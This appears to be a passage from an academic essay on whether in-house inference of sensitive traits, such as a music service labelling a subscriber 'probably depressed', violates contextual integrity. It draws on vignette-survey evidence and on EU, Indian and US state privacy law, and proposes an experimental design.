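The third answer classifies the label by what it claims. In Nissenbaum's scheme, the information type is a kind of content, such as a diagnosis, so a mistaken diagnosis still counts as one. This gives the right result for the careless doctor, but it needs a limit. Someone who invents a rumour about a stranger's health has slandered the stranger, and it would be odd to say he had passed on private information. The difference seems to be that the doctor's mistake came from what the patient confided, whereas the rumour was not based on any information about the stranger. By that test, the music service's label counts whether it is right or wrong, because the service computed it from the subscriber's log. A minimalist apartment that a model makes up for a software engineer is closer to the rumour.

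This answer is the most plausible of the three, but it requires a change to the norm that Nissenbaum needs. The earlier formula for that norm begins with what the service *knows* about the user, and nobody can know a falsehood. It would have to begin with what the service records or assumes about her. Defenders of the strict view don't need to choose an answer for cases 2 to 4, because they find no transfer there whether the label is true or false. Once a label is sold, they have to choose an answer like everyone else.

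False labels are also awkward to remedy. A company can let people correct its inferences, and Chen and colleagues' volunteers valued being able to do so. But the cheerful subscriber can correct her label only by telling a music service about her mental health, which she had never chosen to do.

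## What people expect of companies that infer

Nissenbaum's case against in-house inference depends on a norm that people actually hold. Surveys and experiments show that people object to many companies that infer, but it is harder to tell whether they object to the inference itself, to the company having the data, or to what they think the company will do next.

### How a vignette survey works

A question such as "Do you mind companies analysing your data?" leaves out the recipient, the purpose and nearly everything else that matters in contextual integrity. Researchers therefore use factorial vignettes, which are short invented scenarios with randomly varied details. In an example from Nissenbaum's 2025 lecture, a professor tells the department chair about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent, and respondents judge whether this is acceptable. The example specifies all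 five of the framework's parameters, and a researcher can change any of them.

| Parameter | Nissenbaum's example | A possible variation |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | a professor | a classmate |
| Subject | a student | a teaching assistant |
| Recipient | the department chair | the subject's parents |
| Information type | poor attendance | a low grade |
| Transmission principle | without consent | with consent |

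Two values for each parameter give 32 vignettes, and four values give 1,024. Nobody has to rate them all. Each respondent rates a random selection, often 20 or 30, and a regression estimates how much each detail contributes:

$$R_{ij}=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_k x_{ijk}+u_i+e_{ij}$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of vignette $j$, and $x_{ijk}$ is 1 if the vignette contains detail $k$ and 0 otherwise. The term $u_i$ is the person's general leniency, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. Each $\beta_k$ is the number of points that detail $k$ adds or subtracts when the other details stay the same. Respondents don't have to explain their reasons, which many people find hard.

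*Measuring Privacy* (Martin and Nissenbaum 2016) argues that what people do depends on details that ordinary surveys omit. This answers sceptics who object that people say they care about privacy and then hand over their data anyway. In the study, 569 people rated vignettes that varied who received the information and how the recipient used it. Both made a large difference to whether a flow of sensitive information met people's expectations. The common American division of people into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned" mattered little, and even the unconcerned judged that the vignettes, on average, did not meet their expectations. Respondents also thought commercial use inappropriate for information that people had willingly disclosed. A subscriber has likewise willingly disclosed her listening history to her music service. Kirsten Martin's *Breaking the Privacy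 Paradox* also studies what people expect after disclosing information, and argues that the supposed paradox depends on a particular conception of privacy.

Surveys of this kind may also change the attitudes they measure. In one of Martin and Nissenbaum's pilots for a later study, respondents' average trust in business, on a scale from −100 to +100, was −12 when they were asked before reading the vignettes and −26 when asked afterward. Answers given after reading 30 descriptions of tracking may therefore reflect either an existing norm or a worry caused by the survey.

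### Location data and what it reveals

*What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020), that later study, comes closest to testing attitudes to inference. Martin and Nissenbaum ran three surveys on a nationally representative American panel. In every vignette, someone acquires location data and uses it to figure out whether a person was at a certain place. The second survey added how long the tracking lasted, from a few minutes to a year. The third also added a conclusion related to the place, such as whether someone at a liquor store has a drinking problem. Respondents rated each vignette with a slider from "Definitely Not OK" (−100) to "Definitely OK" (+100).

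| | Place only | Place and duration | Place, duration and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 480 | 483 | 435 |
| Average rating, all vignettes | −28.66 | −35.96 | −46.16 |
| Average when the FBI acquires the data | −0.04 | −11.20 | −35.67 |
| Average when a company such as Yelp does | −47.14 | −46.09 | −46.80 |

Naming the inference lowered the overall average by ten points, mainly because respondents became much less tolerant of the FBI and the city's emergency services. The company's rating hardly moved. The simpler explanation is that respondents objected to the company having the data at all. They may instead have already assumed that companies draw such conclusions, but vignettes that left out the duration got about the same ratings as those that gave "a few minutes", which suggests that people assume the best about whatever a vignette omits. The company in these vignettes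 had acquired its data from sources such as licence-plate readers and fitness apps, whereas a music service gets its log from the listener, so the −47 is weak evidence of how people would judge a music service.

The content of the inference mattered less than Nissenbaum's argument would suggest. Ratings for inferences about chronic illness and a drinking problem did not differ detectably from ratings for inferences about who someone's friends are. Only inferences about how regularly a person votes and whether they attend protests scored noticeably lower, by 7 and 6 points. If people apply the strict norms of healthcare to any fact about health, however a company came by it, the illness vignettes should have scored lower. The comparison isn't clean, though, because each inference came with its own place and the averages include ambulance services, which have good reason to know about an illness.

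The voting result fits the earlier example of an election office that reconstructs people's ballots, although this inference was about how often people voted, not whom they voted for.

Martin and Nissenbaum also found that each step up in duration lowered ratings by about 1.6 points in the second survey but only 0.5 in the third, where the vignettes named an inference. They conclude that people who worry about long surveillance are really worried about what it reveals. This is good evidence that people care about inference, but it covers only what somebody might infer from data they had just acquired.

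A follow-up study tested Nissenbaum's claim that people have norms about meaningful facts, not raw signals. About 300 people recruited online rated 20 vignettes each. For example, some read only that the FBI acquires location data from a mobile phone, while others read that it also uses the data to figure out whether a person was at a liquor store.

| | Location only | Location used to identify a place |
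|---|---|---|
| Data from a mapping app | +25 | −7 |
| Data from social media | +17 | −4 |
| Data from a phone | +8 | −4 |
| FBI acquires the data | +30 | +12 |
| City emergency service acquires the data | +38 | +14 |

People who tolerated the collection of location data thus objected once they read what it could show. In a pilot, respondents had treated "GPS" and "location" as the same thing, so technical precision was not what bothered them. The result supports Nissenbaum's view that meaning matters, but the longer vignettes both name a place and give the recipient a use for the data. A fairer comparison would have told the first group that the FBI uses the data to figure out where a person was.

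It is also unclear how far these ratings reflect a shared norm. Differences between respondents accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings in the first survey and 45% in the third, where the vignettes mentioned inference. Part of that is probably due to how people use a slider. People in other countries may also not share a norm that Americans hold about inference. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025), a record of a symposium on contextual integrity, summarises a vignette survey by Frederic Gerdon of 1,682 people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom about using data for the public benefit. Germans were markedly reluctant to share, and the British strongly preferred more individual control.

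### Advertisements from stated and inferred facts

Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, compare inference directly with disclosure. In their first study, they asked which ways of personalising an advertisement people find acceptable. People were less accepting when a company had obtained the information outside the website where the advertisement appeared. They were also less accepting when the company had inferred a fact than when the consumer had stated it.

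The second distinction is the best evidence for Nissenbaum's position. The consumer sees a targeted advertisement either way, but people still care how the company learned the fact. The distinction resembles the earlier variation in which the subscriber tells the help desk about her depression, except that people in the study were judging advertisements in general.

Kim and colleagues then measured whether this affects behaviour, rather than asking people what they think of a practice in the abstract. Advertisements became less effective when an explanation revealed an unacceptable practice, because people's concern for privacy grew relative to their wish for personalisation. But when people trusted the platform, explanations that revealed an acceptable practice made advertisements more effective. A field test on a loyalty programme's website confirmed this benefit.

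Advertising that keeps data on the user's device also tests the strict view. Google, for instance, proposed that the browser itself should infer a user's interests and store them on the device. On the strict view, this should remove most of the objection, since nobody receives the browsing history. *Understanding Consumers' Perceived Privacy Violations in Online Advertising* (Jerath, Miller and Sokol, 2024) compares six practices, ranging from no advertisements and no tracking to full behavioural targeting. Two of the six keep the data on the device and target people either individually or in groups.

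Cornerstone Research's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Adtech and Consumers Perceived Privacy Violations* (2024) gives results from an earlier version of that experiment. Keeping data on the device only slightly reduced people's sense that their privacy was violated. Contextual advertising, which matches ads to the page instead of the reader's history, reduced it more. People evidently care about more than whether their data reaches a third party.

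A strict theorist could fairly reply that respondents may not believe the data stays on the device, and that ordinary people use the word "privacy" loosely. Even if many people call unwanted targeting a privacy violation, a theory of privacy may have reasons to define the word more narrowly. Nissenbaum can't easily accept the second point, because she presents her theory as faithful to common use.

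*No Cookies For You!* (2025), which Martin and Nissenbaum wrote with Vitaly Shmatikov, reaches a similar conclusion by philosophical argument. It examines three principles behind the "privacy-enhancing" techniques of large technology companies: limiting third parties' access to data, relying on inferences while keeping less raw data, and keeping data on the device. The article argues that even a technique that achieves these aims falls short if it leaves the privacy-violating behaviour unchanged. Under the second principle, the music service would delete its log and keep the label "probably depressed". The company would then hold less data, but the subscriber might well prefer that it kept the log and deleted the label.

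### Employers and chatbots

In the location surveys, with the inference included, respondents rated an employer about one point lower than a service like Yelp. Martin and Nissenbaum note that people resent employers collecting their location outside the workplace. This matches the earlier intuition about the manager who infers depression from sick days.

The closest evidence on emotions is the student survey in *What's Privacy Good for?*, which included inferences about emotional state. Women, older students and non-white students expected more harm overall, though which harms worried them varied with the data and the setting. If a norm against such inferences exists, it matters more to some of the people it would protect than to others, a difference that an average rating hides.

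Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider also describe a talk by Roemmich, Schaub and Martin about a data flow in American employment. The flow may support workers' bodily health while eroding what Nussbaum calls affiliation, roughly the ability to live among others with respect. Roemmich and colleagues do not treat the gain in health as making up for the loss. The case suggests why a worker could object even to an employer who infers distress in order to help.

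Chatbots present a different problem because their role is unclear. At the same symposium, Alisa Frik and colleagues presented a vignette survey of chatbot users that was still at the design stage. The audience debated, without settling, whether naming the tool was enough to identify the sender or whether respondents would also need to know its social role. One participant urged the team to include marketers as recipients, because a chatbot could infer medical facts from what people tell it. People who treat a chatbot as a confidant will probably expect different things of it than people who treat it as a search engine, and perhaps neither expectation is yet a norm.

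Language models can't fill the gap by answering surveys in place of people. Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider report that when Shvartzshnaider and Duddu gave models vignettes from earlier surveys, the ratings varied with the model and the wording of the prompt.

### Testing the stored label

None of these studies isolates case 3, in which the service stores the label and nothing acts on it. Nissenbaum's template concerns whether someone may *share* information, so it requires a sender and a recipient. In the location surveys, somebody always acquires the data and uses it. Kim and colleagues studied advertisements, and the students judged systems that make decisions. Respondents who object in these studies may be objecting to a transfer or a use.

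Some evidence about storage comes close to showing that people object even when nobody new receives their data. In one of the location pilots, ratings fell steeply as the storage period grew. In their later summary, however, Martin and Nissenbaum say that storage length was not similarly significant, which is hard to reconcile with the pilot. They also cite a 2012 survey by Jennifer Urban, Chris Hoofnagle and Su Li in which 46% of Americans said that even phone companies should not keep location data at all. Phone companies need that data to connect calls, so keeping it gives it to nobody new. But the question was about raw data rather than inferences, and people may have feared what would happen to the data later.

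A better experiment would hold the listening history constant and change only what the service does with it. Each respondent would read one of five versions.

| Version | What the service does | Strict view | Nissenbaum's view | Rule on use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | keeps the listening history to recommend songs | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| B | also infers and stores "probably depressed", which nothing uses | lower only if people fear a leak | lower | lower only if people fear misuse |
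| C | infers the label and deletes it within the hour, unread and unused | same as A | lower | same as A |
| D | stores the label and uses it to choose advertisements | same as B | lower | lower than B |
| E | sells the label to an insurer | lower than B | lower | lower than B |

The last three columns show how ratings should compare with version A's if people's judgements follow each view. Comparing A with B isolates the effect of the stored label. Version C is the most useful because it leaves almost no chance of later transfer or use, so if people still rate it below A, they object to the inference itself. A sixth version, in which the subscriber tells the help desk about her depression and the service stores that, would show whether people care how the service learned a fact that nobody uses.

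Respondents might not believe that nothing will happen to the label. The researchers should therefore ask afterwards what people think the service would do with it, and compare those who accepted the scenario with those who didn't. The experiment would also need a large sample. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 60 points on the 200-point scale, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions at the usual 5% significance level. Each version then needs

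$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.84\times 3600}{25}\approx 2{,}260$$

respondents, or about 11,300 for all five. Letting each person rate many versions would be cheaper, but people who see B and C side by side can guess what the researchers are looking for.

### When inference becomes routine

Even a clear result would describe only what people think now, and a norm against inference could fade as inference becomes more common. *What's Privacy Good for?* illustrates this worry with photos and videos. It argues that where posting them online has become normal, contextual integrity cannot identify a violation in the practice, even after new software makes it more dangerous by letting strangers turn old videos into fake pornography.

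*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, describes how companies could bring about such a change. He imagines neutral judges who apply the theory over many years. People notice and resist an abrupt change in how their information flows, but a company that moves in small steps never departs far enough from the current norm for anyone to sue, and each step becomes the baseline for the next. Judges' mistakes also add up in companies' favor. A company that wrongly loses a case can change its practice slightly and try again, but if it wrongly wins, people get used to the practice, and the theory provides no way to restore the old norm.

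Nissenbaum admitted in *Privacy in Context* that her framework appears to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice" that people come to accept as normal. She again replies that entrenched norms must themselves pass the evaluation. In her 2025 lecture, she calls conformity with entrenched norms only a first approximation of her theory. Her full definition, both there and in her 2019 article, requires *legitimate* norms. So if everyone came to accept that music services label their listeners' moods, case 2 would no longer depart from an entrenched norm, but it could still violate contextual integrity if the practice served advertisers at listeners' expense.

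This answers the charge that the theory must approve whatever is normal. But someone still has to question the norm, and an evaluator who checks only whether a flow conforms to it will not. Diamantis also doubts that the evaluation would protect anyone in court, because it requires a judge to weigh freedom, efficiency, democracy, wealth and other values but doesn't rank them, which will usually favor the side with better lawyers. He concedes that rival theories may be worse. One remedy he suggests is to have the theory take one party's perspective, such as that of the person the data describe, when deciding what a context is and what it is for. That would make drift harder, but Nissenbaum would have to give up treating a norm as something all sides share.

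People can expect companies to infer things, in the sense of predicting it, and still think they shouldn't. Sellers of location data were already common when Martin and Nissenbaum ran their surveys, yet respondents rated them at about −50 whether or not the vignettes mentioned an inference. This is some evidence that a widespread practice need not become accepted, though perhaps few respondents knew how widespread it was. Repeating the same vignettes every few years would be a better test of whether norms have drifted.

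People also can't get used to something they have never heard of. A company that wanted listeners to accept mood labels would have to tell them about the labels, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that its advertisements would work less well at first. It would be easier to start with inferences that people like or can see a reason for, such as a playlist for a rainy evening or YouTube's estimates of which users are minors, and add the others later.

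## How privacy law treats inferences kept in-house

Informational norms can be laws, so privacy law is a second place to look for a norm against in-house inference. Unlike survey respondents, legislators have to specify what event makes a rule apply. Some rules apply when a company discloses information to somebody else, and others when it uses information in a certain way. A growing number apply when the company makes the inference, whatever it does afterwards.

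### Rules about disclosure and rules about use

The Video Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 American law, covers a business much like the music service. Congress passed it after a newspaper printed a list of films that Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented. The law lets customers sue a video company that knowingly discloses what they watched. If a company infers from a customer's viewing that she is probably depressed and tells nobody, it has disclosed nothing, so she has no claim under the Act. Like the health norm that Datta and colleagues wrote in logic, which begins "if someone sends", the rule applies only when information is passed on.

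The European Union's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health data, even with the user's consent. This would forbid case 2, in which the music service uses its label to choose advertisements, if the service counts as an online platform. That depends on whether it publishes material its users upload, such as podcasts. The ban doesn't apply to a label that the service stores but never uses.

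India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which the government is phasing in until 2027, is harder to classify. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, it covers any data about an identifiable person, so the label is personal data even though the subscriber never supplied it. The service needs either her consent or a purpose on a closed list of legitimate uses, and it needs new grounds to use the label for a new purpose. But the duty to keep data accurate applies when a company is likely to use them in a decision that affects the person, so it does not seem to cover a stored label that no decision will ever rely on. The Act has no special category for health data and no general right against automated decisions.

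The book also notes that neither Indian nor European law has a test for whether an inference is inaccurate. Suppose the service gives each of 100 listeners a 30% chance of being depressed, and 30 of them are. The score is accurate as a statistic but gives little information about any one listener. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are the candidate's personal data. On the book's reading, the candidate may correct errors in the record of the assessment but not the assessment itself. A listener who isn't depressed could then complain that the database had recorded the model's score incorrectly, but not that the score was wrong about her.

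### Inferred health data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, goes further. Its Article 9 forbids companies to process "special categories" of data, including data on health, sexual orientation, religion and politics, unless an exception applies. For a music service, the only realistic exception is explicit consent. Processing means almost anything a company can do with data, including storing it, so the ban applies even if the company never shares the data.

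The leading case on inferred data is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). The head of a publicly funded body in Lithuania had refused to file a declaration of private interests, part of which the state ethics commission would have published online. The declaration would have named his partner, and readers can often infer someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. The Court held that data that allow such an inference belong to the special categories. Pinsent Masons' *EU court* summarises the ruling as covering any data that can reveal a sensitive fact through comparison or deduction. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, anyone who processes such data needs a lawful basis under Article 9 as well as the ordinary one under Article 6.

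The dispute was about publication, so a rule limited to disclosure would have covered it. The reasoning applies much more broadly, because Article 9 restricts everything a company does with sensitive data. Taken literally, the reasoning covers data before anyone has inferred anything from it. If slow songs at night suggest depression, the listening log might be health data from the day the service first saves it. Nissenbaum rejected the idea that source data automatically takes on the status of the facts inferred from it.

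In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn it. In 2024 it held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even when the customer needs no prescription and might be buying for someone else. So a probable link can be enough, though the Court has not said how probable it must be. Music is much weaker evidence of illness than a medicine order, so the log may well not count as health data. But the label states a health condition, so under the 2023 ruling it counts whether or not it is correct.

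The closest European case to the music service's advertisements is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Schrems v Meta* (2024). Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, kept seeing Facebook advertisements aimed at gay men, although he had not put his sexual orientation on his profile. The Court ruled that his mentioning it at a public event did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation, obtained outside the platform, to personalise advertisements. It also ruled that a platform may not use all the data it holds for advertising without limits on time or type of data. The case doesn't test inference alone, since Meta had collected data from other companies' websites and apps, which is clearly a transfer.

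### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission prepared the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A leaked draft would have reversed the 2022 ruling. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025) explains that Article 9 would have protected only data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait, not traits that a company inferred.

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, illustrated the effect with a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones. The company notices that an employee visits a health clinic at lunchtime, infers a health condition and records it for use in decisions about promotions and tasks. Under the draft, that record would have lost its special protection. The company would still have needed an ordinary legal basis for keeping it, because it is personal data, but not explicit consent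 or another Article 9 exception.

noyb's *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), from the campaign group that Schrems founded, set the leaked draft beside the existing law and warned that the final proposal might differ. It did. Newman (2025) reported that the Commission had dropped the change to sensitive data, and that Anu Talus, who chaired the body of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved".

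The proposal still contains a narrower exception for sensitive data that end up in AI systems by accident. A June 2026 draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), limits it to incidental and leftover data that the developer did not intend to process and had taken steps to keep out. The developer must remove any such data it finds, unless removal is technically impossible or would take a manifestly disproportionate effort. The draft excludes sensitive data that a system acquires directly once it is in use. The exception might cover a recommender that picked up traces of depression while learning people's tastes, but it could not cover a classifier built to detect depression.

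Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports a provisional agreement in May 2026 on the AI half of the package. The half that amends the GDPR is still in progress, and the 2022 ruling still stands. The member states announced their position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, and that final negotiations had to wait for Parliament to agree its own position. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

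### The AI Act's bans on inference

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers the inference itself, so an employer who uses AI to read staff's moods from their faces breaks it even if the system discards every reading within a second.

The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, because the Act defines emotion recognition that way. Commission guidelines from 2025 accordingly exclude systems that judge mood from the content of written text. The manager who works out that an employee is depressed from her sick days and late log-ins would not breach the ban, although the GDPR would still restrict what the manager could record.

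A second ban covers systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A company that sold software that guesses voters' parties from photographs of their faces would break it. The ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and certain sorting of biometric data by the police. Health is not on the list, so the ban doesn't cover a system that infers depression from people's faces.

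Neither ban reaches the music service, which has no biometric data and is not the subscriber's employer.

### Colorado, Washington and California

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and the most direct rules on inference come from the states. Colorado's rules come closest to describing inference alone. The state's privacy act, reproduced in Public.Law's *CRS 6-1-1303*, defines sensitive data to include personal data "revealing" a mental or physical health condition. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations*, in force since July 2023, extend "revealing" to sensitive data inferences, which a company makes from personal data and uses to indicate someone's health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation or citizenship. For example, location data may not be sensitive in general, but they become sensitive when a company uses them to infer that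 someone visited a mosque and, from that, her religious beliefs.

A company needs consent before processing such an inference, and processing includes analysis and storage. Clicking "accept" on general terms and conditions does not count. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* allow an exemption for people over 13, but only if the company meets four conditions:

1. The purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer from the context and from her relationship with the company.
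2. The company permanently deletes the inference within 24 hours of collecting it or of finishing the processing, whichever comes first.
3. The company does not pass the inference to anyone, including its affiliates and the contractors that process data for it.
4. The company uses neither the inference nor the underlying data for any purpose except the one it told the consumer about.

The company must also describe the inference and its deletion in its privacy notice. A service that runs its model on a cloud provider's servers might fail the third condition, because doing so could count as sharing the inference with a contractor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Version 2 of Proposed Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules* (2025), which mostly concerns minors, kept the mosque example and proposed no change to these conditions.

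Colorado also requires a company to disclose the inferences and marketing profiles it has linked to a consumer when she asks for her data, and to do so without incomprehensible internal codes. A service that labeled her "segment 14" would have to explain what segment 14 is.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, defines consumer health data to include data that a company derives from non-health information, by algorithm or otherwise, to link a person with a health condition. Its definition of "collect" includes "infer" and "derive". A company may collect health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or to the extent necessary to provide something the consumer asked for. Guidance from the state's attorney general gives a retailer's pregnancy score as an example of protected data, apparently referring to Target. Consumers can sue under the Act,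 whereas Colorado leaves enforcement to public officials.

California relies mainly on rights that people have to exercise. Under its consumer privacy act, an inference counts as personal information if a business draws it to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or psychological trends. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that businesses must disclose such inferences on request, including those generated internally. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that this duty covers inferences from public information.

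Californians can also tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information to what its service requires. The business has to offer this right only if it handles the information to infer characteristics about people. Regulations in force since January 2026 require a risk assessment when a business uses automated systems to infer such things as an employee's health or performance from systematic observation.

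### The three disputed cases under these laws

The table applies the main laws to the music service, assuming that the subscriber lives where each law applies and has agreed only to the service's general terms.

| Law | Case 2: label chooses advertisements | Case 3: label stored | Case 4: no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Privacy Protection Act, if it covered music | allowed | allowed | allowed |
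| EU Digital Services Act | banned, if the service is an online platform | allowed | allowed |
| GDPR | unlawful without explicit consent | unlawful without explicit consent | unsettled |
| Colorado | unlawful without consent | unlawful without consent | probably allowed |
| Washington | unlawful without consent | unlawful without consent | probably allowed |
| California | she can see the label and limit its use | she can see the label | allowed |
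| India | needs consent for advertising | needs consent for a stated purpose | probably within her consent to recommendations |

The law is clearest on the stored label. Under the GDPR and in Colorado and Washington, the service breaks the law when it saves "probably depressed" beside the subscriber's name, even though nobody has acted on the label or received it. Colorado's exemption does not apply, because the service has no obvious purpose for the label and keeps it for more than a day.

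Case 4 is as hard for lawyers as it is for Nissenbaum. Colorado's rule covers inferences that a company "uses to indicate" a condition, and Washington's covers information that a company processes to link a person with one. A recommender does neither when it chooses the next song. The GDPR is stricter because, after the 2023 ruling, it doesn't matter whether the company meant to learn anything. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in 2024 that whether a trained model contains personal data depends on whether someone could extract them. The subscriber's own numbers are personal data anyway, since the service stores them under her account. If a second network could infer depression from those numbers, as Escobedo and colleagues' network inferred gender, they might count as health data too.

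That gives the service a reason not to check for traces of depression, because building the second network would mean making the inference it was trying to avoid. If it never checks, it can say it found nothing. Ogbogu argues that American privacy laws fail here because they give people rights over records, which a company can find and delete, while a model's ability to infer is spread across its internal numbers. Ogbogu would require companies to audit what their models can infer and publish the results. This would remove the excuse, although the auditors would have to make some inferences themselves.

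### What legal rules show about norms

Many of these laws are consistent with the strict view. Legislators often forbid a harmless act because it makes a harmful one more likely, as with driving after a few drinks. Washington passed its act in 2023, the year after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, when many people feared that prosecutors would obtain records showing who had sought one. On this account, the act bans inferring in order to protect people against later transfers.

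Colorado's exemption is harder to explain by a concern about later transfers alone. The company must delete the inference within a day and share it with nobody, but it must also have a purpose that the consumer would find obvious from the context and the relationship. This limits why a company may infer something, even if it soon deletes the result, and is close to what Nissenbaum says about patients and doctors. Colorado's rule on secondary uses of data is even closer to her theory. In judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, a company may consider what an average consumer would expect, the context in which it collected the data, the type of data and who is processing it.

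The AI Act supports a different account. Its preamble justifies the ban on emotion recognition on the grounds that the systems are unreliable, that workplaces and schools have an imbalance of power, and that the results could lead to discrimination. These are reasons about harm, of the kind Solove would give. The laws also differ in whom they cover. Colorado and Washington protect people as consumers but not as employees, while the EU's ban protects employees and students but not customers. These gaps would be strange if all three laws expressed one general norm against inferring people's states of mind. They look less strange if the norms belong to particular contexts, but some of them probably reflect what lobbyists and legislators could agree on.

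Most of the rules are also too new to count as evidence of an entrenched norm. Washington's legislators wrote "infer" into the definition of "collect", presumably because they doubted that the ordinary word covered it. That suggests they were filling a gap, so in-house inference would have been, in Nissenbaum's terms, a lacuna until recently. Europe is a partial exception. A 1995 EU directive already restricted the processing of health data and data revealing religion or politics, even when the data was not transferred, although the Court confirmed only in 2022 how far this restriction covers deduced facts.

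Breaking these laws therefore doesn't establish a breach of contextual integrity. Social norms don't change when the twenty-four hours end, and a listener who moves from Colorado to a state without such a rule doesn't start to expect mood labels. A law may also protect something other than privacy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists respect for private life and the protection of personal data as separate rights, so someone who holds the strict view can say that a service that stores the label violates the right to data protection but not the right to private life.

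A lawful inference can still breach contextual integrity. A statute that required employers to screen their staff for depression would make the screening legal, but under Nissenbaum's theory the norm must also be legitimate, and this one would probably fail that test given the interests of workers and the purposes of employment. The leaked Omnibus draft is a less extreme example. If it had become law, the courier company could have kept its note about the employee's health without meeting the conditions of Article 9, but the employee would have had just as much reason to object.

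## What changes when the inference is never shared

A law can forbid storing a label without settling why storing it is wrong. The test cases help answer that question by removing the buyer, then the use, then the record, although case 4 restores some use because the inference that the subscriber is probably depressed affects her next song. In a final variation that removes all three, the service computes "probably depressed" and erases it a second later, before any person or program has acted on it.

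### Which objections survive

Many objections to an inference depend on someone else learning of it. The subscriber would be embarrassed if her colleagues found out, and an insurer that found out might refuse to cover her. These objections no longer apply if the service keeps the inference to itself, except when someone learns of it by accident, such as when her flatmate sees her playlists.

Other objections apply only if the service acts on the inference. It could show her advertisements on nights when she is least able to resist them, charge her more because people in low spirits rarely shop around, or steer her towards whatever keeps her listening. All of this is possible in case 2 and none of it in case 3. Case 4 involves a mild form of steering, and whether it is bad for her depends on the songs.

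Two objections apply even if the service tells no one and does nothing with the inference. The first is that the subscriber loses the choice of whom to tell. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, describes showing someone a personal letter as giving up some privacy and gaining some intimacy. The subscriber has lost privacy without gaining any intimacy. She can still tell the service that she is depressed, but it will already have inferred this. The objection is stronger against a manager than against a music company, because an employee may be waiting for the right moment to raise the subject, while few people plan to confide in a streaming service. It also assumes that the label is correct and that the service knows something, which is doubtful if no employee ever reads the label.

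The other is power, because knowing someone's weakness gives a person an advantage even before they use it. Mainz doubts that unequal knowledge is unjust in the way that unequal wealth might be. If one person knows a lot about a woman and another knows nothing, nobody feels that the second has suffered an injustice. But this compares two people who might know about her, while the imbalance here is between the service, which has years of her logs, and the subscriber herself, who has no idea how it reads them. Still, if the service never uses its advantage, it is hard to say what the power amounts to beyond the possibility that the service will use it.

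That possibility belongs with the objections about risk. A label that nobody sees or uses today may escape, or find a use, later.

The 14 harms in *What's Privacy Good for?* fit this sorting fairly well. The definitions of stereotyping and defamation mention leaked information, and most of the others, such as bias and manipulation, require a decision or some other act. A wrong inference requires neither a leak nor an act, and perhaps the same is true of what the paper calls a violation of ethics, which includes subjecting people to predictions solely for the provider's benefit. The students mostly did not see such data as inherently private, but they made exceptions for emotional states and disabilities, the two types closest to the subscriber's label. This somewhat supports the idea that inferring depression is objectionable in itself, although the students were judging systems that make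 decisions.

| Objection | Case 1: sold | Case 2: used in-house | Case 3: stored | Case 4: no label | Guess erased at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment, refusal by an insurer | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Manipulation, pricing, steering | yes | yes | no | mild steering | no |
| Losing the choice of whom to tell | yes | yes | if the service counts as knowing | doubtful | no |
| Power over her | yes | yes | yes | some | hardly any |
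| Risk of later disclosure or use | yes | yes | yes | from the log and the model | from the log and the model |

### The risk of keeping a label

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the stored label gets out through theft, a court order or the sale of the company. The figure is invented, and it assumes that every year is equally dangerous. The chance that the label gets out within $n$ years is then

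$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

which is about 10% after five years, 18% after ten and 33% after twenty. If the service deleted the label within a day, as Colorado's exemption requires, the chance would be about 1 in 18,000.

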